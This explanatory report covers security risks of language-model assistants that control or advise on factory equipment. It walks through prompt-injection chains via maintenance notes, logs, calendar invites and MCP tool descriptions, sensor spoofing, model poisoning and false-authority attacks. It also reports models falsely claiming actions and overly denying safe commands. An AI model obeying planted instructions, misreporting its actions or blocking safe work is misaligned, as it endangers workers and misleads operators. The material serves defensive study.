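# Security risks of language-model assistants that run factory equipment, advise on maintenance and tune production processes

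## How a factory is controlled and where the assistant connects

A factory assistant is a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, connected to a plant's data and software tools. Operators and engineers ask it questions or make requests in ordinary language. Some assistants only give advice, such as explaining an alarm or recommending that someone replace a bearing before it fails. Others can also change the speed of a conveyor or the temperature of an oven. They do this through operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment. Unlike an error in office software, which usually damages data, an error in OT can injure a worker or wreck a gearbox. How far a wrong command gets depends largely on where the assistant connects to the control system and what lies between that point and the equipment.

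### From the conveyor to the business network

In an imaginary packaging plant, line 2 carries cartons past a labelling machine. The lowest level consists of the belt, its motor and the devices attached to them. A light sensor detects each passing carton. A motor drive, an electronic unit that regulates power to the motor, sets the belt's speed.

The level above these is a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that runs a machine or line in real time. Many times a second, it reads the sensors, runs its program and updates the outputs. Its memory holds numbers such as the speed setpoint, the target speed for the belt, say 0.50 metres per second. If the belt slows under a heavy load, the control loop raises the motor's power until the measured speed matches the target again. Anyone who can change the setpoint can change how fast the motor runs without changing the program.

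The program also contains interlocks, fixed rules that prevent an action under stated conditions (engineers build some interlocks into the wiring instead). *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) gives the example of a machine that accepts the command "set machine speed to 100 RPM" while its light curtain (a protective light-beam sensor) is clear, and refuses it when something interrupts the beam. Whether the machine should accept a command depends on its state, meaning the current speeds and levels, which guards are open, and whether the sensors detect a person.

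The safety system is separate equipment. Emergency-stop buttons, guard switches and light curtains feed a dedicated relay or safety controller, which brings the machine to a safe state whatever the ordinary PLC is doing. Designers build it to guard against particular dangers, mostly to people. It will stop the belt when a hand breaks a light curtain's beam, but it usually has no rule against running the belt faster than the labelling machine can label.

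Operators watch and adjust the line from a screen called the human-machine interface, which is often part of a plant-wide supervisory system known as SCADA. One level up, a manufacturing execution system schedules orders and records what the line produced. The top level is the business network, which handles purchasing, accounts and email.

Engineers number these layers with the Purdue model, developed at Purdue University in the early 1990s. Level 0 is the physical process with its sensors and motors, Level 1 is the PLCs, Level 2 is the operator screens and supervisory software, and Level 3 is production management for the site. Levels 4 and 5 are the business and corporate networks. Many plants add a buffer network between Levels 3 and 4 so that no office computer connects directly to a controller. Security monitoring tends to be weaker at the lower levels. *SANS State of OT Security 2025*,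 the OT security company Dragos' reading of an industry survey, describes organisations that can see threats approaching but lose visibility at the layers where the consequences are worst.

The usual account puts language models near the top of this ladder. Joosting's *How LLMs are finding use in industrial applications* places them above the PLCs, SCADA and the manufacturing execution system, and says their outputs generally either inform operators or pass through supervisory checks before changing process variables. This fairly describes common practice, but nothing technical enforces it. The write path, the route by which an assistant's command reaches a controller, can run from an ordinary workstation straight to Level 1.

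### From a typed sentence to a moving belt

A language model on its own only produces text, but tool calling lets a program act on some of that text. A developer gives the model a list of functions, with the purpose of each and the arguments it needs. When a request fits one of them, the model outputs a structured line that names the function and fills in the arguments. An ordinary program recognises the line, runs the function and adds the result to the conversation as text. The model has no direct connection to the machine, but the program will run any call the model outputs unless someone has built in a check.

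Two standards make such connections easy to build. OPC UA (Open Platform Communications Unified Architecture) lets industrial equipment from different manufacturers communicate. A server on the PLC publishes the machine's values as "nodes", each with an identifier and a data type, and client software with the right permissions can read, monitor or overwrite them. On the model's side, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) provides what Inductive Automation (2025), which makes the plant software Ignition, calls a "standardized bridge" between AI systems and outside applications and data. An MCP server offers a set of tools that any compatible assistant can list and call.

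Suppose that an operator on line 2 types "run line 2 ten percent faster". In an assistant built on the pattern of Hofmann, Piechulek and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond touch-based human-machine interface*, the request would travel as follows:

1. The chat program sends the sentence to the model along with standing instructions. These contain the address of the machine's OPC UA server, any login details, and a dictionary of the variables the model may use.
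2. The model outputs a tool call: adjust the speed setpoint of line 2 by 10, in percent.
3. The program runs the "adjust" function, which connects to the PLC, reads the present value of 0.50, multiplies it by 1.10 and writes back 0.55. The function does the arithmetic so that the model doesn't have to.
4. On its next cycle the PLC works with the new setpoint, and the drive speeds up the belt. Interlocks in the program apply here, if anyone has written one that covers the case.
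5. The function's result goes back to the model, which replies that line 2 is now running ten percent faster.

The PLC receives a number from a client with valid permissions. It does not receive the sentence that led to that number, so it cannot distinguish a sensible request from a misreading by the model or an attacker's instruction. None of the first three steps requires checking the machine's state, even though the labelling machine may already be at its limit or a technician may be clearing a jam.

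### A coating machine that takes spoken orders

Hofmann and colleagues at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg built this arrangement on real equipment. They first tested it on a demonstrator, a Siemens S7-1500 PLC whose four variables were a motor speed, a temperature and two text fields. Five language models each received the same 50 commands, which changed between one and four variables at a time. A command counted as correct only if every affected variable ended up with the right value. GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano carried out 96% of the commands correctly, and GPT-5 mini 98%. Two models with downloadable weights, gpt-oss:20b and Qwen3:32b, carried out 90% correctly.

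Stronger models have since replaced all five, so the percentages are a poor guide to an assistant built today, but the errors are more instructive. Nine of the fifteen failed commands involved a wrong sign. For example, GPT-5 raised the speed by 10 when told to reduce it by 10. Qwen3 ran one instruction twice and added 40 to the speed when the operator had asked for 20. GPT-5 nano took "drop motorspeed 5" to mean "set it to 5". Each of these errors produced a valid write. The scoring also counted a request for confirmation as a failure, which makes sense for a test of tool calling, but a plant might well want an assistant to ask.

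The researchers then applied the design to a deployed industrial machine, in which a robot arm sprays polymer onto bundles of wire. Its adjustable values include application speed, nozzle distance and spraying pressure. An operator says, "Start the process, but with 20% higher speed." Speech recognition turns this into text, and a language model running on a local computer outputs two tool calls. One raises the application speed by 20%. The other writes "Apply Coating" to a variable. The PLC recognises this as the name of a complete sequence and sends the robot its job number. While the robot works, the model composes a spoken reply from the results of the tool calls, so the reply confirms that the writes succeeded but does not show what the robot did.

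This design has no safety gate, meaning no check outside the model that allows or blocks each proposed command. Taukoor and colleagues point this out, and Hofmann and colleagues note that developers could add safety levels or human approval. The model can only start sequences that the PLC's programmers have defined, and it can look up a stored minimum and maximum for each process value. But looking them up is optional, and the paper does not say whether the PLC rejects a value outside the range. The model on the coating machine, an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, was not among the five in the 50-command test, and the researchers give no accuracy figure for it. The work shows that a spoken sentence can set an industrial robot moving with only a language model to interpret it. It was a research project with a cooperative operator, and the paper reports no accident or attack.

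### What each job needs to read and write

To change speeds, an assistant needs write access to only one setpoint per machine, and perhaps to a start and stop command. It needs more read access, because to judge whether line 2 can safely run faster, it has to know the current speed, the condition of the machines before and after the line, and the state of guards and sensors.

An assistant that recommends maintenance does not need to write to a controller. It needs vibration and temperature readings, oil analyses, maintenance logs and manuals, and Joosting describes it using these to suggest actions to service personnel. At most, it has to write a work order in the maintenance software. Its advice still affects the machine when a technician acts on it.

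Tuning a process requires the widest access. The assistant has to compare quality measurements with temperatures, pressures and speeds, and then change several setpoints that affect one another. On the coating machine, for example, moving the nozzle faster would ordinarily leave a thinner coat unless something else changed too. Some tuning also changes the constants that determine how sharply a controller reacts when a measured value drifts from its setpoint.

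### Products on sale and products announced

Most of the assistants that automation suppliers describe as available only give advice. Honeywell (2026) began selling its Experion Operations Assistant as decision support for control-room operators in March 2026, after pilots at Chevron and TotalEnergies. According to Magazine Industry USA's *Honeywell launches Experion Cognition platform*, the assistant predicted alarms an average of five to ten minutes ahead in pilots, and staff took the corrective steps. Siemens describes its Operations Copilot as a way to query machine data and get guidance on resolving errors, and its Senseye copilot as a diagnostic aid for maintenance teams.

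Beckhoff, a German maker of PC-based controllers, is harder to classify. Beckhoff's *TwinCAT 3 CoAgent for Operations* describes a product that monitors process values, evaluates alarms and helps technicians find faults, all of which is advice. In Beckhoff's *Physical AI with TwinCAT CoAgent for Operations* (2025), the same product turns spoken commands into industrial robot movements through MCP. The company showed a related exhibit at the Hannover Messe trade fair in April 2026. Industry EMEA's *Natural language control reaches industrial motion systems* reports that the language model in this exhibit interprets the context while the controller enforces timing and safety boundaries. This is a more cautious arrangement than the coating machine's, but a trade-fair exhibit does not show that the system is used in production.

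Many plants use Ignition for operator screens and data collection, and each customer configures whether a connected assistant only advises or can also change plant values. An engineer can change that configuration in an afternoon. Inductive Automation's *MCP Module Early Access*, the forum thread for a preview version released in early 2026, explains that the module comes with no tools. Users write their own scripts, and a single wildcard in a settings file exposes every tool in a project to the connected assistant. About 80% of early users said they wanted the module for help with developing projects, and one who shared his own tools advised against using them in production. Inductive Automation plans the full release, with some ready-made tools, for February 2027. Socket's *ignition-mcp*, a listing in a directory of software packages, describes a third-party server that already offers 43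 tools, some of which write live plant values. The server is read-only by default, and users must explicitly enable each kind of write.

An assistant can also change the control program instead of the setpoints. CODESYS, which makes software for programming controllers of many brands, offers an MCP server that lets a model read and edit the open engineering project. The edits do not affect the machine until the program is loaded onto the controller. In *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion*, Kersting and Benndorf (2026) describe an assistant that wrote a new sorting sequence for a demonstration plant that sorts coloured metal discs. The engineer triggered the compilation and then the deployment to the PLC. They also list Siemens' commercial engineering copilot as capable of deployment.

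Other capabilities were still planned when the suppliers announced them. In June 2025, Siemens planned to let users assign transport tasks to mobile robots through the Operations Copilot (Robotics and Automation News, 2025). Honeywell promised to release Experion Cognition, a control-room platform that it markets as a step towards autonomous operation, in the third quarter of 2026 (SME Channels, *Honeywell unveils AI powered Experion Cognition*). Neither announcement establishes how much the assistant may do without a person (its autonomy level) in a working plant.

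Surveys give larger numbers, but for a much broader category. Rockwell Automation's *90% of Manufacturers Say Digital Transformation Is Now Essential* (2026) reports that AI "augments" 34% of operations, based on 1,560 respondents in 17 countries. In Cisco's *2026 State of Industrial AI Report* (2026), 61% of just over 1,000 respondents said their organisations were deploying AI at scale, though only 20% called the deployment mature. Both companies sell industrial technology, and both samples exclude firms with revenues below $100 million. More importantly, "AI" here includes camera inspection and conventional prediction software, so neither figure shows how many plants use a language model, let alone one with write access.

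A narrower survey suggests that agents, AI systems that carry out tasks through tools, are still rare in at least one area of OT, industrial cybersecurity. Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) reports that 5.0% of respondents had agents in production for this purpose and another 16.2% were running pilots. Only 11.9% had formally mapped which AI-driven decisions could directly affect physical processes, safety systems or operational continuity.

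## How bad instructions and bad data reach the assistant

Hofmann and colleagues tested their coating machine with a cooperative operator, but an assistant in a working plant takes in text and numbers from many people and devices, some of them outside the plant's control. Technicians type notes, suppliers send revised manuals, and gateways pass on temperatures. All of this can end up in the model's input. A threat model sets out who might exploit these inputs, what they want and what access they need.

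### Who might attack

*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) simulates attacks on a control room run by language models. It includes four kinds of attacker: an outsider who sends notices or work requests, an impostor who claims to be a manager or maintenance worker, a compromised supplier, and a helper AI agent under an attacker's control. A factory also has to consider real insiders and people who supply bad instructions or data without meaning harm.

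| Who | What they might want | Access they need |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider | A stoppage, perhaps to extort money; process data to sell | A way to put text in front of the assistant, such as an email or service request, or a stolen login |
| Supplier, or someone who has broken into a supplier's systems | Stoppage or damage at several plants; process data | Manuals, tools, updates or models that the plant already accepts |
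| Insider | Damaged equipment, scrapped product, or data for a competitor | An ordinary account for the chat program or the maintenance software |
| Careless user | To finish the job | Normal access, plus a wrong number, an old document or an unapproved tool |

The aims in the table come from general reasoning about factories because there is no good count of attacks on factory assistants.

Attackers also differ in what they know. In *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics*, Huang, V B and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of attacker. White-box attackers know the whole system, grey-box attackers know parts of it, and black-box attackers can only send inputs and watch what happens. Huang and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical, though these often take much trial and error. A factory insider starts with an advantage because they know the machines' names and which alarms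 their colleagues take seriously.

### Typed requests and false authority

The simplest route is for someone to type a harmful request into the chat window, perhaps adding that the plant manager has approved it. Unless other software checks who is typing and what that person is allowed to do, the model's only evidence for the claim is the text of the conversation. The assistant can then respond with a recommendation or, if it has the tools, a command.

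*Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry* (Chigullapally, Vittala and colleagues, March 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a malicious user tells a maintenance-scheduling assistant to arrange an emergency shutdown and disregard the usual protocols. The assistant has no input or authorisation checks, so it complies and production halts. This failure is plausible, but the example is not evidence that it has happened at any plant or that a current model would comply.

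Lee and colleagues tested false authority and other attacks in a simulated nuclear plant controlled by five model-run operators. The attacker could send up to ten messages per session, adapting each to the responses. An attack counted as successful only if the plant lost one of six critical safety functions. False authority succeeded in 37.8% of sessions against GPT-5.4 mini and 54.2% against Claude Haiku 4.5, more often than urgency or gradual escalation. When the researchers replayed 149 recorded sessions against four models, the success rate for false authority fell to between 6.5% and 22.6%, and urgency worked better against two of the four. The simulator is an abstract text model of a plant, and the percentages depend on which attacks were used, so they can't predict the risk at a factory.

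Impostors can also deceive stronger models. *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models as personal assistants with access to simulated payment apps and private data, while another model posed as a trusted contact or an authority. On the Chinese-language tasks, attack success rates ranged from 16.9% against GPT-6 to 84.3% against Qwen3-8B, a small model. No model checked more than 32% of the claims it could have verified. Models also reported actions they had not taken, such as calling the police. The tests involved consumer fraud and no machinery, but a factory assistant that falsely reported alerting the shift supervisor would also be dangerous.

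### Instructions hidden in documents

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when the attacker hides the text in material that the model reads while working for someone else. In a factory, that material could be a manual, an alarm log, a work order or a supplier's service report.

*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes the underlying problem as a mismatch of authority, in which hidden text influences the system although its source has no right to direct it. The model receives its standing instructions, the user's question and the retrieved documents as one body of text and has no dependable way to tell information from commands. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) adds that agents connected through MCP often treat retrieved content as an authoritative part of the task. *AgentSys* (2026) points out that a user can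 innocently set off the attack by asking for the wrong document, and that an attacker can plant the same text in many documents at once.

For example, at the imaginary packaging plant, a contractor with an ordinary account in the maintenance software writes a note about the belt motor on Line 2. Most of the note accurately describes a routine inspection, but it includes a one-sentence instruction, worded like a site rule, to shut the line down.

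1. The note sits in the maintenance database. It contains no program code, so a conventional virus scanner has nothing to find.
2. The next morning, a supervisor asks the assistant which maintenance jobs are open on line 2. The program searches the database and adds the note to the conversation.
3. The model now has both the supervisor's question and the contractor's sentence in front of it. In a successful attack, it treats the sentence as an instruction.
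4. The result depends on the assistant's tools. A read-only assistant recommends a shutdown in its summary. An assistant connected to the maintenance software can file an urgent shutdown request. If it has a write path to the stop command, it can output that tool call, and the program runs it.
5. In this last case, the PLC carries out the command and the belt stops. The chat log shows the supervisor's question and the assistant's action. To find the cause, an investigator has to read the note.

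The contractor could also leave out the instruction and lie. If the note falsely claims that the motor bearing overheated yesterday, it would be reasonable for the assistant to request a shutdown. A filter that looks for suspicious commands would miss the note because it contains no commands.

### What the injection experiments found

*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, 2026) reports the experiment closest to this example. Five models produced six kinds of industrial document, including work orders based on sensor logs and technicians' notes. The researchers put malicious instructions either in the source documents, as the contractor does, or at the end of the prompt. Of 3,000 attempts, 65.1% succeeded. The success rate for instructions in source documents was 57.0%.

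Instructions to replace true information with false information worked best, succeeding in 97% of attempts on the work-order task, compared with 27% for instructions to leave information out. The choice of model mattered even more. Attacks succeeded 84% to 90% of the time on three small models with downloadable weights, 55.8% on GPT-4o and 10.7% on a Claude Sonnet model (the paper calls it version 4.6 in one place and version 5 in others). Even on the Claude model, 45% of the falsification attempts succeeded. In one test, the model flagged a planted passage as suspicious, but its warning repeated the confidential reference number that the attack was meant to extract.

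Watson and colleagues used synthetic documents and counted an attack as successful whenever telltale text appeared in the output. Their figures therefore measure how often planted text reaches the output, but not whether a technician would have acted on the resulting work order. Later experiments on maintenance assistants come closer to measuring that.

Outsiders can put text in computer security logs more easily than in maintenance notes. A web server records the addresses and usernames that visitors send it, so an outsider only has to send a request. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tested what happens when a model reads such logs for a security team. For each test condition, they generated 200 log entries and planted text in the 120 that recorded attacks. GPT-4o mini then had to classify each entry, summarise it or recommend a response.

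A false claim to speak for the security team got an attack classified as harmless 68% of the time, while a blunt order to ignore previous instructions never did. Summaries were the most vulnerable, and text that imitated the end of the log and then gave a reassuring verdict succeeded in 96% of cases, usually because the summary left out the attack or played it down. The strongest of the three defences the researchers added reduced the average success rate across all attacks and tasks from 26.6% to 11.8%.

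Factory records differ in that an outsider usually can't write in a technician's log, and many plant records contain only numbers. The finding about summaries is more relevant, because summarising logs and notes is a large part of what an advisory assistant does. The percentages do not carry over, because Pandey and Bhujang tested one small, now old model on synthetic logs and gave it no tools. Their study also shows how quickly such figures become outdated. They built a simulator based on earlier published attacks, which predicted that the blunt order would succeed 92% of the time when the model had no added defences, but the actual success rate was zero.

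In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) showed that hidden text can make an assistant operate physical devices. Using their own accounts, they attacked Google's Gemini assistants by putting instructions in the titles of calendar invitations. An attacker needed only the victim's email address and a calendar that accepted the invitation. The assistant read the planted title when the user asked about upcoming events. When the user later typed an ordinary reply such as "thanks", the assistant opened the windows, turned on the boiler or switched on the lights.

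Google had tried to prevent this kind of chain. The part of the assistant that read the calendar could not directly start the part that controlled the home. But it passed its output to a central model that could start both, and the planted text took effect there. Nassi and colleagues demonstrated 14 attacks but did not measure how often each one succeeds. They reported the attacks to Google in February 2025, and Google added several defences in response, including more requests for confirmation before sensitive actions.

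The same chain could occur in any factory assistant that reads outside text and can operate equipment. It would probably be harder to carry out, because the assistant may have no access to email or calendars, the plant's network may keep outside messages away from it, and an interlock may block the final command. The experiment involved household devices and an earlier version of Gemini, so it is weak evidence of how likely such an attack is in a plant. But it does show that separating the component that reads from the component that acts is not enough if text can pass between them through a shared model.

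### False sensor readings

An attacker can also falsify sensor readings instead of text. *RIPA* (2026) describes such an attack on robots that use ROS 2, a widely used set of robot software. One program turns distance readings into a short written description of the robot's surroundings, which goes into the model's prompt. The attacker publishes false readings on the robot's internal message system ten times a second, which makes the description false without tampering with the prompt or the physical sensor. The attacker needs access to the robot's internal network, for example through a compromised program on the robot.

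False sensor readings can look normal. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) lists four ways to falsify readings: replaying old ones, adding a slowly growing error, scaling the values, and altering several sensors in a coordinated way. The paper reports that these methods also appear in the literature on industrial control. An attacker might get in through the sensor network, a gateway, or the data-collection interface.

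The size of the error also matters. In an experiment with simulated electricity demand, *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) added 600 megawatts, about one and a half times the system's usual forecasting error, to the readings for ten time steps. A much smaller change would have been indistinguishable from noise, and a much larger one would have set off a simple alarm. In this scenario, the attacker aims to shift the system's estimate of demand while its written explanations still describe normal operation.

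On line 2, the consequences of a false belt-speed reading would depend on where someone alters it. If this happens between the PLC and the assistant, the assistant gives bad advice, but the PLC and its interlocks still have the true speed. If it happens between the sensor and the PLC, the PLC controls the belt with the false reading, and any interlock that uses the same reading may also fail.

### Malicious tools and poisoned models

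Some attacks come through the assistant's own software. A model decides which of an MCP server's tools to call by reading their descriptions. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *MCP-38* that the protocol does not check these descriptions and that most monitoring systems do not show them. Whoever writes a description can therefore hide instructions for the model in it. The description of a harmless-looking unit converter, for example, could steer an assistant towards the wrong tool or the wrong values. Reviewing the tools once is not enough, because a server can change them after the engineer has approved them. MCP also does not require servers to prove their identity cryptographically.

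Shen and colleagues cite two cases from software development. They report that attackers placed malicious files in public code repositories in early 2025, and that a developer's assistant read one of the files and then leaked data from private repositories. In the second case, a vulnerability in mcp-remote, a widely used connection program, could let a malicious server run commands on the user's computer. Neither case involved a factory, but an engineering workstation with a similar assistant may be connected directly to the PLCs.

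Poisoning happens earlier still, when an attacker corrupts a model's training examples or alters the finished model so that it behaves normally until a particular trigger appears. Huang and colleagues review experiments in which researchers poisoned models that plan robots' actions. A seemingly ordinary command, or something in the robot's surroundings, then set off a malicious sequence of actions. A plant could download such a model from a public site, or create one by training a model on maintenance logs that someone has tampered with.

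Chigullapally and colleagues describe an aerospace company whose assistant learned from manipulated logs to play down warnings about overheating turbines. They use the past tense but name no company or date, so the story is best read as another illustration. The review *LLM in the Middle* (2025) lists model poisoning as requiring full knowledge of the model, whereas other supply-chain attacks, such as exploiting a compromised software component or a fake plugin, require no inside knowledge. For most plants, an untrustworthy add-on is therefore probably the more immediate concern.

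### Stolen accounts

An attacker with an operator's password can send requests from a valid account without having to trick the model. The assistant handles them as it would the operator's own. Stolen accounts are a proven way into industrial companies. Chigullapally and colleagues recount one case that didn't involve a language model, the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel pipeline company. The attackers used a compromised account for remote access, and the attack interrupted fuel supplies across the southeastern United States.

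An assistant could make a stolen account more useful to an intruder. Without an assistant, the intruder has to work out which variable in which PLC sets the speed of line 2. An assistant like the one on the coating machine already has that information, so the intruder can ask for a change in plain language. It could also collect process data from several systems and summarise it for the intruder. This is an inference from how such assistants work. Lee and colleagues, for example, explicitly left stolen operator credentials out of their simulation.

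### Errors without an attacker

An assistant can also produce a wrong value without anyone interfering. If a model is asked for a pressure limit it has no reliable information about, it may decline to answer or make up a plausible number. Chigullapally and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which an assistant at an oil refinery suggests a plausible but unsafe pressure for a distillation column, which damages the equipment.

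The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess in this way. Its AA-Omniscience test asks factual questions and lets models decline to answer. The "hallucination rate" is how often a model guessed instead of declining when it could not answer correctly. The lowest rates in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* in late 2026 were 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort, followed by 8% for LFM3-1.7B.

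The hallucination rate leaves out the questions a model got right, so it differs from the share of all answers that are wrong. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy on the test, at 79%. If a model with that accuracy guessed on half of the questions it didn't get right, it would give a wrong answer about one time in ten. The test doesn't cover any particular plant's equipment, and an assistant that can look up the right manual should have less need to guess.

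Models do not always give the same answer, even to easy questions. A new Google DeepMind test measures how often models get easy questions right every time, and the best one scored 92.4% (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*). Wording can also matter, and Huang and colleagues cite research in which robots behaved differently when told to "pick up" a ball than when told to "grab" it. An engineer who sees a command work once has therefore learned little about how reliably it will work.

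*GridAnchor* (2026), a study of AI agents in energy systems, notes that the usual checks look for corrupted measurements, but that a model can start from correct measurements and still report something false. Misreading a unit is one way this can happen. Suppose the manual for line 2's labelling machine gives a maximum speed of 100 feet per minute, or about 0.51 metres per second. If the assistant reads the figure as 100 metres per minute, it will take the limit to be 1.67 metres per second, more than three times the real limit. It could then propose a setpoint far beyond what the machine can handle, even though the sensors are working and the manual is right.

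The document may also be out of date. If the plant has replaced the labelling machine with a slower model but left the old manual in the database, the assistant can accurately quote the old machine's speed limit, with the correct units and page number. A supervisor who checks the quotation against that manual won't catch the error.

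## Changing machine speed: why the same command can be safe or dangerous

Many speed commands are safe at one moment and dangerous at another. This makes them harder to judge than a limit copied from the wrong manual, which is always an error. On line 2 of the imaginary packaging plant, raising the belt speed from 0.5 to 0.6 metres per second could help an operator catch up on a late order. An hour later, the same command could jam the line or leave a worker with too little protection.

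### What a 20% increase does to line 2

Suppose the cartons on line 2 are 0.6 metres apart. At 0.5 metres per second, one reaches the labelling machine every 1.2 seconds, which is as fast as the machine can label. At 0.6 metres per second, one arrives every second. In six seconds, six cartons arrive but the machine labels only five, so one has to wait. If the space for waiting cartons, called a buffer, holds 20, it fills in two minutes.

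Whether this matters depends on the state of the machines. If the buffer is empty, only ten cartons pile up during one minute at the higher speed. If 18 cartons are already waiting, the buffer fills in 12 seconds. If the labelling machine has stopped, even an empty buffer fills in 20 seconds. The command is the same in each case, and 0.6 metres per second may be well within the belt's own permitted range.

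The belt also takes longer to stop at the higher speed and travels farther before it does. Under constant braking, the stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, so raising the speed by 20% increases the distance by 44%. If the belt slows by 1 metre per second every second, it travels 18 centimetres before stopping instead of 12.5. The stopping time rises by 20%, from 0.5 to 0.6 seconds.

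That extra tenth of a second affects the light curtain. A light curtain does not physically keep anyone out, so it has to be far enough from the hazard for the machine to stop before a person gets there. DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026), guidance from Germany's statutory accident insurers, gives the current formula:

S = (K × T) + D + Z

S is the required distance, K is the speed at which a person approaches, and T is the total time from detection to standstill. D allows for how far someone can reach through the detection zone before the device responds, and Z covers measurement errors and similar uncertainties. At the standard walking speed of 1,600 millimetres per second, an extra 0.1 seconds of stopping time adds 160 millimetres to the required distance. A curtain that was exactly far enough away at the old speed is now too close by that amount, even though it still detects people and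 stops the belt.

Good installation practice prevents this for speeds within the machine's tested range. DGUV's *Prüfungen an BWS* (2021), a checklist for inspecting such devices, requires the distance to be sufficient even under the worst operating conditions. *Overrun measurement*, from the safety equipment maker Pilz, describes how the company checks this. A mechanical hand interrupts the curtain while the machine runs at its highest speed, and the worst of ten measurements sets the distance. For presses, the *Machine Guarding eTool* from OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, also calls for using the stopping time under worst-case conditions.

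The curtain on line 2 is far enough away for a belt speed of 0.6 metres per second if inspectors tested the line at 0.7, but it may not be if they tested at 0.5 because nobody expected the belt to run faster. The brakes may also have worn since the last inspection. An assistant given only the current and requested setpoints cannot tell whether the change is safe.

### Why the wording of a command is not enough

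Safety engineers have long judged a command's danger by its context. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), they list each command a controller can give and ask when it would cause harm. Thomas, in *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, gives the example of a car's computer shifting into park while the car is moving. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) explains that the method also covers commands that come too late, last too long or never come.

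Taukoor and colleagues apply the same idea to software that screens an assistant's commands. They call safety "text-identifiable" if the correct decision for each command is the same in every machine state under consideration. A good enough filter could then decide from the wording alone. They prove that this is impossible for many industrial commands, and the proof needs only one command whose correct decision changes with the machine's state.

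A filter that receives only the words of the earlier example, "set machine speed to 100 RPM", has the same input whether the light curtain is clear or blocked. If it always gives the same answer to the same input, it is wrong in one of the two cases. Answering at random does not help. If the filter allows the command with probability *q*, it is right with probability *q* when the curtain is clear and 1 − *q* when it is blocked, so the expected number of correct answers across the two cases is *q* + (1 − *q*) = 1.

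A larger model or better training cannot change this, because the necessary information is not in the input. Adding "the curtain is clear" to the command does not help unless something verifies that claim. However, the proof counts blocking a safe command as an error. A filter that refuses everything would never let a dangerous command through, but it would make the assistant useless for changing speeds. A filter could also leave the decision to another check that has the machine state.

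### Fifteen commands, each in two machine states

Taukoor and colleagues tested language models on 15 pairs of cases they wrote. Each pair uses the same command with two machine states that require opposite decisions. In twelve pairs, the two states differ in only one value, and nine of those twelve pairs involve a speed. For example, a mixer may run at 350 RPM when its tank is half full but not when it is 5% full. A filling pump may go to 90% speed when the container holds 500 grams but not when it holds 3,850 grams.

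Four models with downloadable weights had to allow or deny 50 combinations of command and state, including the 30 that made up the pairs. They first received only the command, then the command with the machine's rules, and finally the command, rules and state. The researchers asked each question five times and used the most frequent answer. A pair counted as correct only if the model got both decisions right.

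| Model | Pairs correct, text only | Pairs correct, with rules | Pairs correct, with rules and state | Single decisions correct, text only | Single decisions correct, with rules and state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 34% | 56% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 13 of 15 | 66% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 58% | 68% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 11 of 15 | 36% | 86% |

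Without the state, no model could reliably tell the two cases in each pair apart. The only three successes came from models that gave different answers to identical prompts. Adding the state helped three of the four models. To check whether the models were using the state values, the researchers swapped the two states in each pair, which reversed the correct decisions. Mistral Small 24B then got 14 pairs right, and Llama 3.1 8B got one. Before the swap, Llama had denied 94% of the commands even though it had all the information it needed.

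Raw accuracy, the share of single decisions that a model gets right, can hide this problem. With text alone, Mistral Small 24B denied every command and scored 66%, while Mistral 7B allowed every command and scored 34%. The scores differed only because 33 of the 50 cases were unsafe. If 33 had been safe, Mistral 7B would have scored higher. Balanced accuracy, which gives safe and unsafe cases equal weight, was 50% for both models, the same as for a coin toss. A plant that compares products by raw accuracy could therefore choose one because its usual answer happens to be correct for most of the test cases.

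The test also had no option to withhold a decision, which would often have been the best response. When Qwen 2.5 14B received the rules but not the state, it gave no clear verdict in 37 of the 50 cases. In some replies, the models mentioned that machine values were missing, but other replies may just have had the wrong format. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) proposes evaluating industrial assistants with a method that accepts "verify", "hold" and "escalate" as valid actions when the evidence is poor. The method also scores the proposed action separately from the diagnosis, because an assistant can correctly identify a fault and still recommend something dangerous.

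The scores are a poor guide to current assistants because all four models are small and old, and 15 pairs are too few to estimate how reliable a model is. The researchers wrote the commands and all the rules except the filling station's, which came from a real PLC program. They also supplied complete, current and clearly labelled state values, whereas a plant's data may be late, incomplete or false. No command ran on a real or simulated machine. The proof does not depend on any of these choices, but the test does not show how well a stronger model would use state data from a working plant.

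### What text-only filters catch

Some developers add a content filter, a separate model that flags requests that look harmful. Taukoor and colleagues tested two such filters, Llama-Guard 3 and Granite Guardian 3, on 209 commands for a conveyor, a mixing tank, a safety door and a filling station. They did not give the filters the rules or the machine state.

| Kind of command | Number | Flagged by Llama-Guard 3 | Flagged by Granite Guardian 3 |
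|---|---|---|---|
| Asks to bypass a protection | 87 | 53 | 85 |
| Requests a value outside the permitted range | 35 | 4 | 27 |
| Claims that someone has given approval | 10 | 1 | 7 |
| Breaks an interlock in the current state | 28 | 0 | 12 |
| Harmless in normal operation | 49 | 2 | 26 |

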